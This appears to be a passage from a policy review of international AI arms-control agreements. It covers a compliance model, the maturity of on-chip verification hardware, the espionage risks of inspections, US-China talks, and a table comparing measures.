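They use a simple model to ask when a state would keep such an agreement. Mutual compliance is worth 1 to each side and winning an AI race is worth *W*. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. Let *r* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the first side to cheat wins if it does not. Each side does better by complying when

*W*(1 − *r*)*q* < 1.

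| Value of winning (*W*) | Risk of catastrophe in a race (*r*) | Agreement holds if the first cheat's chance of winning (*q*) is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | below 74% |
| 2 | 10% | below 56% |
| 2 | 33% | below 75% |
| 3 | 33% | below 50% |

Aarne and Petrie think a *W* of up to 1.5 and an *r* of at least 10 per cent are reasonable. With those values, a cheat would need odds of about three to one to make cheating worthwhile. The other rows show how much the required odds depend on *W*, which nobody can measure. The model also assumes that conquest by a rival is no better than extinction. A state that would much rather be conquered than wiped out has more reason to risk a race than the formula implies.

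The two kinds of agreement differ in how much advantage they give the first side to cheat. Under verification alone, the victim's chips are unrestricted, so the victim can abandon the agreement as soon as it detects the violation, and *q* stays fairly close to 50 per cent. Under enforced rules, a state that secretly finds a way around the restrictions can use its chips freely while its rival's chips remain restricted. The rival may need a long time to unlock them, and *q* could be much higher. With a *W* of 1.5 and an *r* of 10 per cent, cheating is worth 0.74 if *q* is 55 per cent and 1.08 if *q* is 80 per cent, so the verification agreement would hold at the lower figure and the enforced one would fail at the higher.

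As long as the restrictions work, however, enforced rules give much more warning. A state that wanted to leave the agreement openly would have to build new chips without the restrictions, which would give its rivals time to react. The worst case is a software flaw that lets one state unlock many chips at once. That state could also refuse to sign any update that fixed the flaw. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable, if it works well enough to control the risks.

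Aarne and Petrie's main exception is a world in which a state could gain a lasting advantage, or cause a catastrophe in the attempt, before anyone responded to its violation. The ability to respond quickly would then be worth little, and verification alone would be dangerous, because every state would hold a large stock of unrestricted chips that it could immediately turn to forbidden work. With almost instant monitoring, the violation would have to succeed within perhaps hours, which Aarne and Petrie thought implausible in April 2025. It is more plausible if, as Forethought estimates, enough extra compute could shorten an intelligence explosion to under a day.

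### How ready is the hardware?

No government could rely on chips to enforce an agreement today. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. These include on-chip counters that measure training, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, and built-in enforcement.

| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | usable now |
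| Power monitoring | usable now to find large clusters, but not to identify AI training on its own |
| Software that recognises training | usable now with cooperative operators |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | near-term |
| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | needs research and development |

Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, but they are meant for finding faults, and a determined owner could probably falsify them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure counters, and another 4 years to spread them widely enough. If that work had started in April 2026, it would finish between late 2031 and 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers a narrower task, protecting weights from theft, achievable on current hardware.

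Older chips would remain a problem after the new ones arrived. At the recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year, the 20 million H100 equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025 would be less than 1 per cent of the total four years later. But 20 million is about 12 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

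Rivals would also have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make its own security processor, and that every device could contain both and lock itself if their outputs differed. They guess that this kind of duplication might raise the cost of security from about 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent.

### What inspection gives away

In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit was also a chance to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty that followed left underground tests legal. Daley, who recounts the episode, sees both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept.

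Inspectors need enough access to see whether a state is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this conflict helps to explain why arms control is so rare. The conflict is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. A fermenter, for example, can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, whereas a missile silo has one purpose and is easy to recognise.

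Data centres are easy to see but can mix civilian and military work. An inspector checking how a site uses its chips could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings do military work. A government planning to sabotage the site would want the same information.

Daley argues that progress on one part of AI verification can worsen another. Better analysis makes it easier to spot a forbidden training run in power readings, but also easier to deduce a laboratory's research schedule from them. An inspected state may therefore share less data, because its rival's future AI might extract more from whatever is stored. Less data leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more intrusive inspections.

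This argument applies best to detailed, continuous data. A random check of serial numbers reveals little beyond who owns a chip, and better software would not extract much more from it. As a remedy, Daley proposes designing inspections so that the inspected state can see exactly what its rival collected, kept and passed on. He considers it still conjecture whether this would work against a capable intelligence service.

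Monitoring would also give governments power over their own citizens. An authority that can withhold a chip's licence could do so to harm a political opponent or a commercial rival of a favoured company. Aarne and Petrie would limit the technology to specialised AI chips. They consider verification-only agreements less open to abuse because such agreements add no direct means of control.

### Who would agree?

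Aarne and Petrie's model implies that even a country well ahead in AI might join an agreement. With a *W* of 1.5, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning does better by agreeing once the risk of catastrophe in a race exceeds about 17 per cent. But the model assumes an equal agreement, and a freeze at current levels would leave China behind.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the objection that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It argues that the United States should encourage a mutual deal by threatening to "throttle" China's progress. The subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests that Washington would not slow China's progress if both countries paced their own. The threat could also encourage China to buy or smuggle more chips before talks began, as it has before new export controls.

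A less demanding agreement might be easier to reach. In Daley's example, each country declares its largest training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, so both get warning of surprises and can keep developing AI. The leader would have to believe that its lead was temporary, because it would gain little from this agreement if it expected a short lead to bring a lasting monopoly.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to prepare to slow AI research without committing to it. They are unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm, and look for steps that would be worthwhile even if the danger proved small. These include faster work on verification technology and more disclosure by AI companies. They discuss the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would require developers to report confidentially on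 catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. That would give the government some of the domestic oversight that Sytsma and Moon think a state needs before it can reassure a rival.

Fist and colleagues also want to extend the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. A longer lead would give the United States more time to respond to a Chinese breakout, but it would also make a freeze less attractive to China, which is Salib and Goldstein's concern.

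The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. Before their leaders met in September, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that on 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel could help a government find out whether an attack by AI agents was deliberate, and so respond sooner. It would not reveal a hidden data centre. To find one, the two countries would need to exchange information about their chips and let inspectors check it.

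### The measures compared

The effects below assume that both sides adopt the measure.

| Measure | Breakout time | Detection time | Response time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap chips and chip factories | up to a decade or more | shorter, since rebuilding is conspicuous | longer if rivals must rebuild too | people lose the use of existing AI |
| Cap new chips | stops shrinking as compute grows | little change | little change | algorithms keep improving |
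| Delete the strongest models | months longer if no copy survives | no change | longer for a state that complied | nobody can prove that no copy survives |
| Chip registry with random checks | longer if fewer chips are hidden | shorter | no change | misses chips that never entered it |
| Data-centre inspections and training records | little change | shorter at known sites | no change | exposes secrets and misses hidden sites |
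| Matched reserves | shorter, unless a lock works | no change | shorter | the same reserve can serve a breakout |
| Chips that only report | short | shorter | short, since rivals' chips are unrestricted | fails if a brief violation is decisive |
| Chips that enforce rules | long, unless a state gets around the rules | shorter | long if rivals' chips stay locked | one flaw could free one side's chips |
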